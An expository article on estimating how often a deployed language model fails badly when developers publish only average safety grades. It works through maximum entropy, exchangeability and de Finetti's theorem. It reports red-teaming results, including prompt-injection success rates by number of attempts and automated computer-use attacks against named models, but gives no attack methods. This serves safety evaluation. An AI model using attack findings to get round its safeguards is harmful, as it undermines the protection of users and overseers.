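# Estimating a Deployed Model's Rare-Failure Rate from Published Averages: Maximum Entropy and Exchangeability

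## What is being estimated, and from what

Companies that develop large language models test them for harmful behaviour before release and publish some of the results, usually in a document called a system card or model card. Most of what they publish is summary statistics, such as an average grade, rather than individual test results. A reader deciding whether to rely on the model usually wants to know how often it will fail badly once people are using it. Maximum entropy is one possible way to estimate this from an average, because it is a rule that turns an average into a full set of probabilities, including those of rare and extreme results. Statisticians and philosophers disagree about when to trust the rule.

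Suppose a developer reports that it collected 100 outputs from a model, that a grader scored each output for harm as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and that the grades averaged 0.01. Grades of 0.75 or more count as failures. The reader wants to know the failure rate.

An average of 0.01 over 100 outputs means that the grades add up to 1. Only five sets of grades do that:

| Grades above zero | Failures among the 100 |
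|---|---|
| one output at 1 | 1 |
| one at 0.75, one at 0.25 | 1 |
| two at 0.5 | 0 |
| one at 0.5, two at 0.25 | 0 |
| four at 0.25 | 0 |

So the reader cannot tell whether the test contained a failure. Working that out would be retrodiction, an inference about outputs already in the test. But the reader wants a prediction, an inference about a further output. A failure is an output that a fixed grading procedure marks as unacceptable, and the failure rate is the probability that the model's output is a failure when the prompt is drawn from a stated distribution.

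In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used an automated grader with the same five grades and cut-off. They also explain that very small rates matter because a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, will produce one harmful output a day on average.

### How one prompt can give both a failure and a pass

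A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding), and at higher temperatures less probable tokens come up more often. Two runs of the same prompt can therefore diverge early, with one becoming a refusal and the other a harmful answer.

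Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often this happens. Larsen gave four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters 876 harmful prompts, 20 times each, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. An automated judge labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18 to 28% of the prompts. Some of that is measurement noise. Even at temperature zero, labels changed for 5 to 12% of prompts, which Larsen attributes to small numerical variations in the hardware and inconsistency in the judge.

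Twenty draws per prompt will miss most rare failures. Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 outputs at temperature 1 for each of 313 harmful prompts. Llama-3.1-8B failed on 1.6% of the prompts with a single greedy output per prompt, but failed at least once on 74.0% of them over 10,000 draws. For Phi-4, another open model, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. These are small models, and the percentages may not hold for the largest commercial ones, but any model that samples its outputs can show the same pattern.

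The quantity behind these results is the per-prompt failure rate: the probability that one sampled output to a given prompt is a failure. Angell and colleagues call it query-risk, and other papers call it elicitation probability. If D(c) is the share of prompt c in the distribution of prompts and q(c) is its per-prompt failure rate, then

failure rate = Σ D(c) × q(c),

where the sum runs over all prompts. The failure rate is thus an average of per-prompt failure rates, weighted by how often each prompt comes up.

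The formula implies that a failure rate means little without a stated distribution of prompts. OpenAI built its main safety benchmarks around cases that its earlier models handled poorly, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. The text around a prompt matters too. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful single-turn requests without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product places before the user's words), and to 99.53% on the company's consumer site, which supplies one. The corresponding failure rates are 5.33% and 0.47%, which differ by a factor of about eleven.

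Very different models can also share a failure rate. Suppose one model fails 1% of the time on every prompt, and another always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest. Both have a failure rate of 1%. But if we choose a prompt at random and send it 100 times to each model, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, for the first model and 1% for the second.

### Distributions, averages and entropy

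A probability distribution is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, the probabilities adding up to 1. Its average, or expected value, comes from multiplying each outcome by its probability and adding the products. Here are two distributions over harm grades, both with an average of 0.01:

- A gives probability 0.99 to grade 0 and 0.01 to grade 1.
- B gives probability 0.96 to grade 0 and 0.04 to grade 0.25.

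The failure rate is 1% under A and zero under B. A and B differ only in the tail, where a distribution's rare, extreme values lie, and the average does not distinguish them.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, or equivalently how uncertain someone is who knows only the distribution. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …),

in units called bits. A fair coin has an entropy of −(0.5 × −1 + 0.5 × −1) = 1 bit, the most that two outcomes allow. Distribution A is close to certain, and its entropy is low: the common outcome contributes 0.014 bits and the rare one 0.066, for a total of about 0.08. The same calculation for B gives about 0.24 bits.

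Maximum entropy picks, from all distributions that meet given constraints, the one with the greatest entropy relative to a reference distribution. The reference distribution is the one the rule picks when there are no constraints. Someone who sees no reason to favour any of the five grades might give each a probability of one fifth. With that reference, the rule ranks B above A but selects neither. Among all distributions with an average of 0.01, it selects one that gives every grade some probability and therefore implies a failure rate above zero.

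The constraint concerns the average of the distribution that produced the grades, but the developer's 0.01 is the average of 100 particular grades. Using 0.01 in the constraint assumes that the two averages are equal. The grades of another 100 outputs could easily average 0.005 or 0.02, and confidence bounds account for this variation.

### Where the method adds something

If a developer reports the share of outputs that were failures, the reader already has the number they want. When each failure counts as 1 and every other output as 0, that share is the average score, p. Only one distribution over these two outcomes has an average of p, the one that assigns probability p to a failure and 1 − p to anything else. Maximum entropy therefore returns that distribution, whatever the reference distribution, as long as the reference allows both outcomes. Given the 5.33% from Claude Fable 5.1, for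 example, the method returns 5.33%. It doesn't resolve doubts about the sample size or the choice of prompts.

The method therefore matters only when the target differs from the published average. They differ in the running example because the developer published an average over the whole severity scale, and the reader is asking about the top of it.

A second case is the chance of at least one failure in many tries. If every try fails independently with probability p, the chance over n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Real tests depart from this formula. Anthropic reports results from an outside benchmark of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent will read. Against an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, attackers succeeded 0.6% of the time with one attempt, 4.9% with ten and 6.5% with fifteen. Independent attempts at 0.6% each would give 5.8% with ten and 8.6% with fifteen.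 One would expect this kind of shortfall if successes cluster in certain scenarios, because further attempts add little where the attacker has already succeeded or has hardly any chance. A reader with only the single-attempt average would have to assume something about that clustering to work out the other two figures.

The spread of failures over prompts is worth estimating as well as the average rate, because a developer can fix one bad prompt more easily than failures spread thinly over many. In a different test from the same system card, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 computer-use scenarios, 2,800 in all. It succeeded twice against Claude Fable 5.1, in two different scenarios, and five times against Claude Opus 5 with its reasoning mode on, all in one scenario. The averages are 0.07% and 0.18%, and Anthropic rightly says that the difference is indistinguishable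 from noise. But the five successes are 2.5% of the attempts in the scenario where they occurred, and nobody could work that out from the 0.18%.

### Exchangeability

Arguments for and against maximum entropy often depend on whether outputs are exchangeable. A sequence is exchangeable if reordering its items never changes its joint probability. Tosses of a fair coin are exchangeable because heads-tails has the same probability as tails-heads, and the same holds for any reordering of a longer sequence.

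Exchangeable items need not be independent. Suppose a coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, with even odds on which. Heads-tails and tails-heads each have probability 0.16, so order makes no difference. Yet a first toss of heads is evidence that the coin favors heads, and it raises the probability of heads on the next toss from 0.5 to 0.68. Drawing from an urn without replacement can have the opposite effect. If the urn holds 99 white balls and one red, the red ball is as likely to come out second as first, because 99/100 × 1/99 = 1/100. But drawing it first lowers the probability of drawing it second from 1/100 to zero.

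The biased coin is the better analogy for learning a model's failure rate from its outputs, and Bruno de Finetti's theorem on infinite exchangeable sequences makes the analogy exact. The theorem assumes that the order of the outputs carries no information. If a test draws five outputs from each of 20 prompts, outputs from the same prompt may be exchangeable with each other but not with outputs from other prompts. The sequence is then only partially exchangeable.

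### Why readers have only summaries

All of this would matter less if developers published every grade. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) reports a preliminary audit of nine public disclosures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, dated from 2023 to May 2025. Only one measured result in the nine came with exact counts of both harmful cases and trials, and none came with information on how strongly results within the test depended on one another. Some newer disclosures are better, such as the one that gives exact counts for the computer-use attacks. But the 94.67% for Claude Fable 5.1 comes with a margin of error and no number of prompts.

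The model card for Claude 2, one of the nine documents, doesn't give the number of harmful responses. Anthropic tested 328 prompts with five sampled responses each and found four cases in which the model produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur points out that this gives a rate per prompt, about 1.2%, whereas users receive responses, and the rate per response can't be recovered. If one bad response was enough to flag a prompt, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses could have been bad, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2%.

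Some disclosures contain no failure rate. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* lists automated safety results only as changes from the previous model, such as +0.10%, and a reader cannot turn a change into a failure rate without knowing the starting point. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims in 16 public documents from 12 developers and could verify only 21% of them directly from the material released with them. The main obstacles were vague wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure and lack of access to the test's context. Tests by outside organisations do not reliably supply the missing information. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), system cards frequently mention such tests with little detail about method.

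Kaur argues that laboratories already hold most of the missing figures, so cost explains little of why they are unpublished. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that detailed transcripts might reveal hazardous information. This is a serious objection to releasing the outputs themselves, but a much weaker one to releasing sample sizes and confidence intervals, which the same paper lists as part of a substantial disclosure. Even complete records would not settle every question. Anthropic says that some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of investigations to characterise well, and regards this as an inherent limitation of behavioural testing.

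### Four views of what the average supports

Some hold that maximum entropy is the right rule for the reader of the running example, because any other distribution with an average of 0.01 would build in information that the reader does not have. Others defend it as an approximation that, under certain conditions, comes close to the answer of a full probability model of exchangeable outputs. More cautious statisticians hold that the average gives only bounds on the failure rate, and that choosing a single value between them takes a further assumption. Some researchers, supported by work like that of Angell and colleagues, hold that the tail must be studied from its own data, by sampling until the rare failures appear or by using methods that make them appear sooner.

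## Maximum entropy as a rule for reasoning from averages

The physicist Edwin Jaynes introduced maximum entropy as a general method of inference in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* (1957). A physicist may know a system's average energy without knowing which energy state it is in, and many probability distributions over the possible states fit the same average. Jaynes proposed choosing the one with the greatest entropy, because it is "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information".

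For Jaynes, a probability describes what someone knows and need not equal any physical frequency. A distribution with less entropy than the constraints allow would express more certainty than the information supports. With no constraints, the rule spreads probability evenly, so it extends the principle of insufficient reason, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities that one has no reason to tell apart. Williamson and Landes (2013), in *Objective Bayesianism and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, describe a modern version of the position with three norms: the strengths of our beliefs should be probabilities, they should fit the evidence about physical probabilities, and they should otherwise favour no possibility over another more than necessary.

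Jaynes took his measure of uncertainty, entropy, from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Shannon proved in 1948 that entropy is the only measure (up to a choice of units) that changes continuously with the probabilities, grows with the number of equally likely outcomes, and comes to the same total whether one learns an outcome all at once or in stages.

The standard illustration comes from Jaynes's *Brandeis Lectures* (1963). Someone has thrown a die many times and reports only that the average was 4.5, whereas a fair die would average 3.5. Maximum entropy gives the faces from one to six probabilities of 0.054, 0.079, 0.114, 0.165, 0.240 and 0.347. Each probability is about 1.45 times the one before.

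Real dice need not follow that pattern. In *Where Do We Stand on Maximum Entropy?* (1978), Jaynes examined a die that the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf had thrown 20,000 times in the nineteenth century. The average was 3.598. From that alone, the rule makes each face slightly more probable than the one before, but three and four came up least often, at about 14% each. Jaynes concluded that the die was a little too long in the direction that joins those two faces, and added a second constraint to represent this. He treated failed predictions in general as evidence of a missing constraint. That is reasonable for someone who has Wolf's full table of results, but a reader who has only the average could not detect the mismatch.

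### Deriving the formula

Let outcome k have the value O_k and the reference probability r_k. The entropy of a distribution p relative to the reference distribution r is

H(p; r) = −Σ p_k ln(p_k / r_k),

which is zero when p equals r and negative otherwise. (The natural logarithm, ln, changes only the units.) We want the p that makes this as large as possible while the probabilities add up to 1 and the average Σ p_k O_k equals a given number a. The usual technique is to add one term for each constraint, with unknown coefficients μ and λ, known as Lagrange multipliers:

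L = −Σ p_k ln(p_k / r_k) + μ(Σ p_k − 1) + λ(Σ p_k O_k − a).

At the maximum, the derivative of L with respect to each p_k is zero:

−ln(p_k / r_k) − 1 + μ + λO_k = 0, and therefore p_k = r_k × exp(μ − 1 + λO_k).

The factor exp(μ − 1) is the same for every outcome, so p_k is proportional to r_k exp(λO_k). Dividing by the sum of these terms, Z = Σ r_k exp(λO_k), makes the probabilities add up to 1:

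p_k = r_k exp(λO_k) / Z.

The average increases with λ, so only one value of λ gives the average a. The distributions the formula produces for different values of λ form an exponential family. If a developer publishes several averages, each has its own multiplier, as lecture notes from the University of Warwick show.

This solution is the maximum. Any other distribution q with the same average has a lower relative entropy than p, by exactly Σ q_k ln(q_k / p_k), which is never negative and is zero only when q equals p.

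### The answer for the running example

For the five grades of the running example, a uniform reference distribution makes every r_k one fifth, so it cancels out. If we write x for exp(λ/4), the five probabilities are in the ratio 1 : x : x² : x³ : x⁴, and the constraint on the average becomes

(x + 2x² + 3x³ + 4x⁴) / (1 + x + x² + x³ + x⁴) = 0.04.

The solution is x ≈ 0.0385, or about 1/26, which makes λ about −13. The probabilities of the five grades are then 0.9615, 0.0370, 0.0014, 0.000055 and 0.000002. Adding the last two gives a failure rate of about 5.7 × 10⁻⁵, or one output in 17,600.

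Each grade is 26 times less probable than the one below it. The reader has no evidence that harm falls off at this constant rate. The constant ratio follows from the uniform reference distribution, and the average only sets its size. A model that usually either refuses or complies in full would produce grades that cluster at both ends of the scale, and no value of λ can reproduce that from a uniform reference.

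### Counting sequences

The oldest defence of the rule is that the maximum-entropy distribution is the one that can come about in the most ways. In the running example we can count the ways exactly, by working out how many orders each of the five possible sets of grades can occur in:

| Grades above zero | Possible sequences | Share of all sequences |
|---|---|---|
| one at 1 | 100 | 0.002% |
| one at 0.75, one at 0.25 | 9,900 | 0.22% |
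| two at 0.5 | 4,950 | 0.11% |
| one at 0.5, two at 0.25 | 485,100 | 10.97% |
| four at 0.25 | 3,921,225 | 88.69% |

For example, a single grade of 1 can fall in any of 100 places, and four grades of 0.25 can fall in any four. There are 4,421,275 sequences in total. Only the 10,000 sequences in the first two rows contain a failure. If all the sequences are equally likely, the chance that the test contained a failure is 10,000 / 4,421,275, or 0.23%. Each of the 10,000 sequences contains exactly one failure, and any given output is the failure in 100 of them. The chance that a given output is a failure is therefore 100 / 4,421,275, or about 2.3 × 10⁻⁵.

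That is less than half of the maximum-entropy figure, but the gap shrinks as the test grows. With the same average, the count gives about 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ for 1,000 outputs and about 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ for 10,000. This happens because the number of sequences with a given set of frequencies grows roughly as exp(N × entropy), where N is the number of outputs. For large N, nearly all the sequences with the required average have frequencies close to the maximum-entropy frequencies.

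The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption that all sequences are equally likely is hard to accept. It means that before the test the reader expected an average grade of 0.5 and a failure rate of 40%, because two of the five grades count as failures. The observed total was much lower, and under this assumption the probability of getting exactly that total was about 6 × 10⁻⁶⁴. Anyone who saw such a result would give up the assumption.

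The count is also a retrodiction, whereas most readers want a prediction. Porta Mana (2017), in *Maximum-entropy from the probability calculus*, observes that writers on maximum entropy rarely make clear whether their probabilities are predictions or retrodictions, and that most derivations cover only retrodiction. Combinatorics and symmetry are enough for retrodiction, but prediction needs a further assumption that links the outputs already seen to the next one. Equal likelihood doesn't provide that link, because if all sequences of 101 grades are equally likely, the chance that the 101st output is a failure is 40% whatever the first 100 were.

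### The consistency axioms

John Shore and Rodney Johnson (1980), in *Axiomatic Derivation of the Principle of Maximum Entropy…*, defended the rule without any appeal to counting or to the meaning of entropy. They asked what any reasonable method of inference from averages must satisfy, and their guiding idea was that two ways of using the same information should lead to the same result. *Comment on "Rényi entropy yields artificial biases not in the data"* (2019) contains a plain statement of the axioms. Applied to harm grades, they come to this:

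- The method gives a single answer.
- Relabelling the grades does not change the answer.
- It makes no difference whether the reader handles separate groups of grades, such as failures and non-failures, one at a time or all together.
- If the reader has separate information about two systems, it makes no difference whether the reader handles the systems separately or jointly.

Shore and Johnson concluded that only maximising entropy, or relative entropy where there is a reference distribution, satisfies all four.

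Most of the dispute is about the last axiom. Suppose a developer publishes one average for harmfulness and another for factual error, and nothing about how the two are related. Maximum entropy then makes the two grades independent. If each kind of failure has a probability of 1%, the probability of both in one output is 0.01%. But the same confusing prompts might well cause both failures.

Uffink (1995), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, argues that the proofs of uniqueness are flawed or rest on unreasonably strong assumptions. A wider class of rules also meets the reasonable part of the requirements. These rules maximise a Rényi entropy,

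ln(Σ p_kᵅ) / (1 − α),

where α is a positive number other than 1. As α approaches 1, the formula approaches ordinary entropy. The Rényi entropy of two independent systems is the sum of their separate entropies, so a reader who knows that the systems are independent gets the same answer either way. Only a reader who knows nothing about their relation will get a joint distribution in which they are correlated.

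The estimated rate of rare failures depends heavily on α. With a uniform reference and an average of 0.01, setting α to ½ gives a failure rate of about 0.37%, roughly 65 times the ordinary maximum-entropy figure. Setting α to 2 gives the two lowest grades probabilities of 0.96 and 0.04 and every other grade zero, so the failure rate is zero.

Defenders of Shannon's entropy reply that independence is the right default. *Nonadditive Entropies Yield Probability Distributions with Biases not Warranted by the Data* (Pressé, Ghosh and colleagues, 2013) argues that probabilities for separate events should multiply when no data couple them, and that a rule that violates this introduces correlations the data don't support. *Rényi entropy yields artificial biases not in the data and incorrect updating* (2018) makes the same objection to Rényi's entropy. By contrast, *Generalized Maximum Entropy* (2025)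 recommends the wider family of entropies for strongly correlated systems, with examples from economics and ecology.

The defenders are right that a reader should not assume a particular correlation without evidence, but this does not justify confidence that there is none. When an average comes from many outputs to the same few prompts, it is more natural to expect correlation, and the axioms then give no strong reason to accept 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ over the alternatives.

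### The minimax argument

Peter Grünwald and Philip Dawid (2004), in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, justify the rule as a cautious choice. In a hypothetical game, the reader announces a probability for each grade, then learns the grade of one output and receives a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability they gave that grade. An opponent chooses the true distribution, which can be any distribution with an average of 0.01. The reader wants the "minimax" announcement, the one with the lowest worst-case expected penalty.

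With a uniform reference, the maximum-entropy probability of grade k is exp(λO_k) / Z, where Z is now the sum of exp(λO_k) over the five grades. The penalty for that grade is ln Z − λO_k. The expected penalty depends on the true distribution only through the average grade, which is fixed, so it is ln Z − 0.01λ whatever the opponent does. This equals 0.17 nats, or about 0.245 bits. Any other announcement would have a higher expected penalty if the opponent chose the maximum-entropy distribution. A reader who announced a probability of zero for grades above 0.25 would risk an infinite penalty.

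This argument is sound for a reader who cares equally about the whole scale and accepts the logarithmic penalty. Grünwald and Dawid also show that other penalties lead to other versions of entropy, each with its own best answer. The reader in the running example cares only whether an output is a failure. Suppose this reader announces only a probability of failure and pays the logarithmic penalty on that. The highest failure rate compatible with the average is 0.01 / 0.75, or 1.33%, which occurs when every output is graded either 0 or 0.75. For any announcement below one half, the expected penalty rises with the true failure rate, so the worst case is a true rate of 1.33%, and the best announcement against it is also 1.33%. This is about 235 times the usual maximum-entropy figure. The same argument from caution supports both figures, but for this reader's question it supports the higher one.

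### Dependence on the reference distribution

Few readers would really regard all five grades as equally likely before a test. Suppose that an earlier model from the same developer received the five grades with frequencies of 0.97, 0.005, 0.005, 0.005 and 0.015. Its outputs were mostly harmless, but when they were harmful they were often as harmful as possible. The average was 0.0225 and the failure rate 2%. With these frequencies as the reference distribution and the new average of 0.01, λ is about −1 and the results are quite different:

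| Grade | Result with uniform reference | Reference from earlier model | Result with that reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9615 | 0.970 | 0.9849 |
| 0.25 | 0.0370 | 0.005 | 0.0040 |
| 0.5 | 0.0014 | 0.005 | 0.0031 |
| 0.75 | 0.000055 | 0.005 | 0.0024 |
| 1 | 0.000002 | 0.015 | 0.0057 |
| Failure rate | 0.0057% | 2% | 0.8% |

The failure rate is now about 140 times as high, although the published average has not changed. Weighting each of the 4,421,275 sequences by its probability under the earlier model's frequencies also raises the chance that the test contained at least one failure from 0.23% to 90%.

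Even a reader who insists on a uniform reference must decide what it is uniform over. If the grader had used 101 grades, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, maximum entropy with an average of 0.01 would make each grade half as probable as the one below it. The probability of a grade of 0.75 or more would then be about 3 × 10⁻²³, although only the scale had changed and the model was the same. The relabelling axiom does not prevent this, because it covers renaming grades, not splitting one grade into several.

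Teddy Seidenfeld (1986), in *Entropy and Uncertainty*, presented this sensitivity as a general defect. Two people can impose the same empirical constraints on different lists of possibilities and get different answers, which is also the classic objection to the principle of insufficient reason. Jaynes had already proposed a remedy in the 1963 lectures, which was to give the list a reference measure based on what one knows about the problem, including its symmetries. This is often feasible in physics, where theory identifies the states that should count equally, but a scale of harm grades has no comparable theory. Data from an earlier model are a better basis for the measure than symmetry, but the estimate of the tail then depends mostly on those data and little on the new average.

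### Dependence on what the rule is applied to

The rule also applies to a whole sequence of outputs. Suppose the possibilities are all sequences of n grades, the reference is uniform, and the expected average grade must be 0.01. By the same derivation as for a single output, the probability of a sequence is proportional to the exponential of a multiple of its total grade. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so this probability is a product with one factor for each output. The outputs are therefore independent, and each has the same failure rate of 5.7 × 10⁻⁵.

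Independence means that the reader can never learn from the outputs. After 50 failures in a row, the probability that the next output is a failure would still be 5.7 × 10⁻⁵. Jaynes showed this behaviour in a textbook example, mentioned in the LessWrong discussion *The Zen of Maxent as a Generalization of Bayes Updates*. In it, a "poorly informed robot" gives equal probability to every sequence of N yes-or-no results, so its probability for the next result stays at one half however many results it has seen.

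A third possibility is to apply the rule to per-prompt failure rates. Suppose a developer reports that 1% of outputs were failures, averaged over many prompts. If we apply the rule to sequences of passes and failures from one prompt, we get independent outputs with a failure rate of 1%, as though every prompt carried the same risk. If we instead apply it to the per-prompt failure rate q, with a uniform reference distribution between 0 and 1, we get a density proportional to exp(−100q). Many prompts then have rates near zero and a few have rates of several percent, so someone who sends the same prompt repeatedly is less likely to see at least one failure than if every prompt had a 1% rate.

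Both answers fit the published 1% and maximise entropy. The rule cannot determine which one to use, because someone must choose the variable before applying it. For language models, a spread of per-prompt rates is more realistic, but that judgement comes from experience with models, not from the average.

### Conflict with ordinary probability

Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony (1971), in *Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory*, argued that the rule conflicts with the laws of probability. Their example was about energy states, but it works equally well with grades. Before seeing any test result, the reader gives each grade a probability of one fifth. Consider the middle grade, 0.5. If the reader then learns that the expected grade is a, maximum entropy gives the middle grade a probability of

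1 / (x⁻² + x⁻¹ + 1 + x + x²),

where x again depends on a. This equals one fifth when a is 0.5 and is lower for every other value of a. With a at 0.01, it is 0.0014.

By the laws of probability, the reader's initial probability must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold after learning a, weighted by how likely each value of a is. Those probabilities never exceed one fifth, so their average can equal one fifth only if they are all one fifth. The reader must therefore have been certain from the start that the expected grade would be 0.5, which is inconsistent with claiming to be ignorant about the model.

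Tribus and Motroni (1972), in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, saw no inconsistency. In their view, "the expected value is the midpoint" and "I have no reason to favour any value" lead to the same distribution because they express the same information. Friedman (1973), in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes*, answered that this assumes what is in dispute. The first statement is based on evidence that fixes the expected value, while the second expresses a lack of evidence. Friedman's reply seems right, because someone who has examined a million outputs and found an average of 0.5 knows much more than someone who has examined none.

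Friedman also considered the case where the reader knows only that the expected value lies within some interval, but this does not help. Suppose the reader allows for sampling error by requiring an expected grade between 0.005 and 0.02. The rule gives the same result as if the expected grade were known to be 0.02, the end of the interval nearest to 0.5. The failure rate becomes 4 × 10⁻⁴, seven times the earlier figure.

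In 1972 the physicist Arthur Hobson instead accepted the conclusion. Hobson argued that if the background information does not link one trial to another, it is reasonable to be certain that the long-run average will equal the expected value. This certainty may prove wrong, but only because the information was incomplete. Shimony (1973), in *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities*, replied with the example of a die. All we know is that it is a cube with one to six spots on its faces. Its centre of mass could be anywhere inside it, and most positions would favour some faces over others. Being certain of a long-run average of 3.5 means giving all those positions a probability of zero, which is inconsistent with not knowing where the centre of mass is. Shimony attributed the problem to the independence that appears when the rule is applied to whole sequences, which turns a lack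 of information about links between trials into near-certainty that there are none. Shimony also extended the original proof to cases in which no outcome lies exactly at the midpoint, as with a die.

A language model's unknown disposition is like the unknown centre of mass. It affects every output, and we test the model to learn about it. A rule that excludes most of the disposition's possible values from the start cannot describe how we learn from the test.

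Defenders also reply that a constraint on an expected value describes the reader's own probabilities and is not an event. Friedman and Shimony used a law about learning that some event has occurred, so it does not apply to the constraint. This removes the formal contradiction, but a published average of 100 grades is an event, and the reader still needs a way to get from that event to the constraint. In *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle* (1996), Uffink finds Jaynes's argument for equating expected values with observed averages unsatisfactory, and shows that whether maximum entropy conflicts with Bayesian updating depends crucially on this step.

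Seidenfeld's 1986 paper shows that maximum entropy and Bayesian updating agree when the reference distribution is uniform and the constraints amount to learning that certain events did or did not happen. It also shows that when the constraints are averages of the kind Jaynes used for dice, no probability model of exchangeable throws gives exactly the maximum-entropy predictions. Porta Mana accepts that the match is inexact and treats the rule as an approximation to such a model, which can be good when there are many observations. On this account, maximum entropy is no longer a principle, and how far to trust it depends on the size of the approximation error.

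## Maximum entropy as an approximation to an exchangeable model

A reader with a full probability model of exchangeable outputs needs no special rule for averages, because the ordinary laws of probability give the chance that the next output is a failure when the earlier ones averaged 0.01. Depending on what the reader assumed before the test, that chance can be nearly the same as the maximum entropy answer, or 100 or 400 times as high.

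### De Finetti's theorem

Suppose each output has one of K possible results. In the running example K is 5, one for each grade. De Finetti's theorem concerns an endless series of outputs. If the series is exchangeable, the probability of any particular sequence of N results has the form

P(sequence) = ∫ q₁^n₁ × q₂^n₂ × … × q_K^n_K × p(q) dq.

Here n₁ is the number of outputs in the sequence with the first result, n₂ the number with the second, and so on, so the counts add up to N. The set q = (q₁, …, q_K) contains the long-run frequencies that the K results would have in the endless series. The product of powers is the probability of the sequence if the outputs were independent and had those frequencies. The mixing distribution, p(q), describes how probable the reader considers each set of frequencies before seeing any results, and the integral averages the product over all such sets, weighted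 by p(q). De Finetti proved the theorem for two possible results in the 1930s, and *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* (2024) credits its most general form to Hewitt and Savage.

Anyone who regards the order of the outputs as irrelevant must therefore reason as though the language model had fixed but unknown frequencies, and learn about them from the results. The online notes *Exchangeable Random Sequences* give the updating rule for a coin like the earlier biased one, but whose chance of heads is either 75% or 25%. After n tosses with h heads, the odds that it is the 75% coin are 3^(2h − n) to 1. Seven heads in ten tosses bring the odds to 81 to 1 and raise the probability of heads on the next toss from 50% to 74.4%. That probability would never exceed 75%, even after a thousand heads in a row, because this mixing distribution gives no weight to any higher frequency.

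As *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) points out, the theorem establishes that a mixing distribution exists but does not specify its shape. For a reader with full results, the choice of mixing distribution matters less as the sample grows, because under mild conditions the updated distribution concentrates around the observed frequencies. A reader with only an average can't rely on this, since many sets of frequencies share the same average.

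Porta Mana, following de Finetti, holds that probability theory can express inductive reasoning in numbers but cannot justify it. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* instead presents the theorem as a solution to David Hume's problem of why the future should resemble the past. Porta Mana's position fits our case better, because a reader who treats future outputs as exchangeable with tested ones has already assumed that the future will resemble the test.

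### Finite series

The theorem assumes an infinite sequence, and the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *De Finetti theorem* notes that the formula can fail for a finite one. It fails for the urn with 99 white balls and one red. Drawing the red ball makes a second red impossible, but in a mixture of the kind above, one failure can never make another less likely.

Diaconis and Freedman (1980), in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, bounded the discrepancy. For m outputs from an exchangeable series of n, where each output has K possible results, there is a mixture of i.i.d. distributions that matches the probability of every event involving those m outputs to within 2Km/n. If the number of possible results is unlimited, the bound is m(m − 1)/n. They also gave examples showing that neither rate can be improved.

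In the running example, m is 101 (the 100 tested outputs plus the next one), so the error is at most 1,010/n. This bound falls below 10⁻⁵ once the series is longer than about 100 million outputs, which a model answering a million queries a day produces in a little over three months. The bound applies to probabilities calculated before the reader learns the average, but conditioning on an improbable average can enlarge the error. Still, for a widely used language model, the finite length of the series is a minor concern compared with the choice of mixing distribution.

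### From an average to the next output

Porta Mana gives the exact answer to the reader's question under any exchangeable model:

P(next result is k | average) = ∫ q_k W(q) p(q) dq / ∫ W(q) p(q) dq.

W(q) is the probability that N outputs with long-run frequencies q have the published average. To calculate it, we list every set of counts with that average and add up their probabilities, each of which is

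N! / (n₁! × … × n_K!) × q₁^n₁ × … × q_K^n_K.

For 100 grades with an average of 0.01, the five such sets are the ones in the running example. The formula weights each q by how well it fits the average and how plausible it was beforehand, and takes the weighted mean of q_k.

That is the prediction. For the retrodiction, the share n_k/N takes the place of q_k and goes inside the sum over sets of counts. Porta Mana stresses that the two answers can differ greatly when N is small. (One passage in that paper appears to swap them. It lists prediction first and then describes the "first question" as a matter of combinatorics, which fits only retrodiction.)

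The simplest mixing distribution is flat, with every set of long-run frequencies equally probable. This makes every set of counts equally probable too, because the probability of one particular sequence is proportional to n₁! × … × n_K! and the number of sequences with those counts is N! divided by the same product, so the product cancels when the two are multiplied. For example, the 3.9 million sequences with four grades of 0.25 have the same total probability as the 100 sequences with a single grade of 1. The counting argument described earlier instead made every individual sequence equally probable.

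Each of the five sets of grades therefore has a probability of one fifth. Two of them contain a failure, so the chance that the test contained one is 40%. The retrodiction, which is the chance that any given tested output was a failure, is 0.4 × 1/100, or 0.4%.

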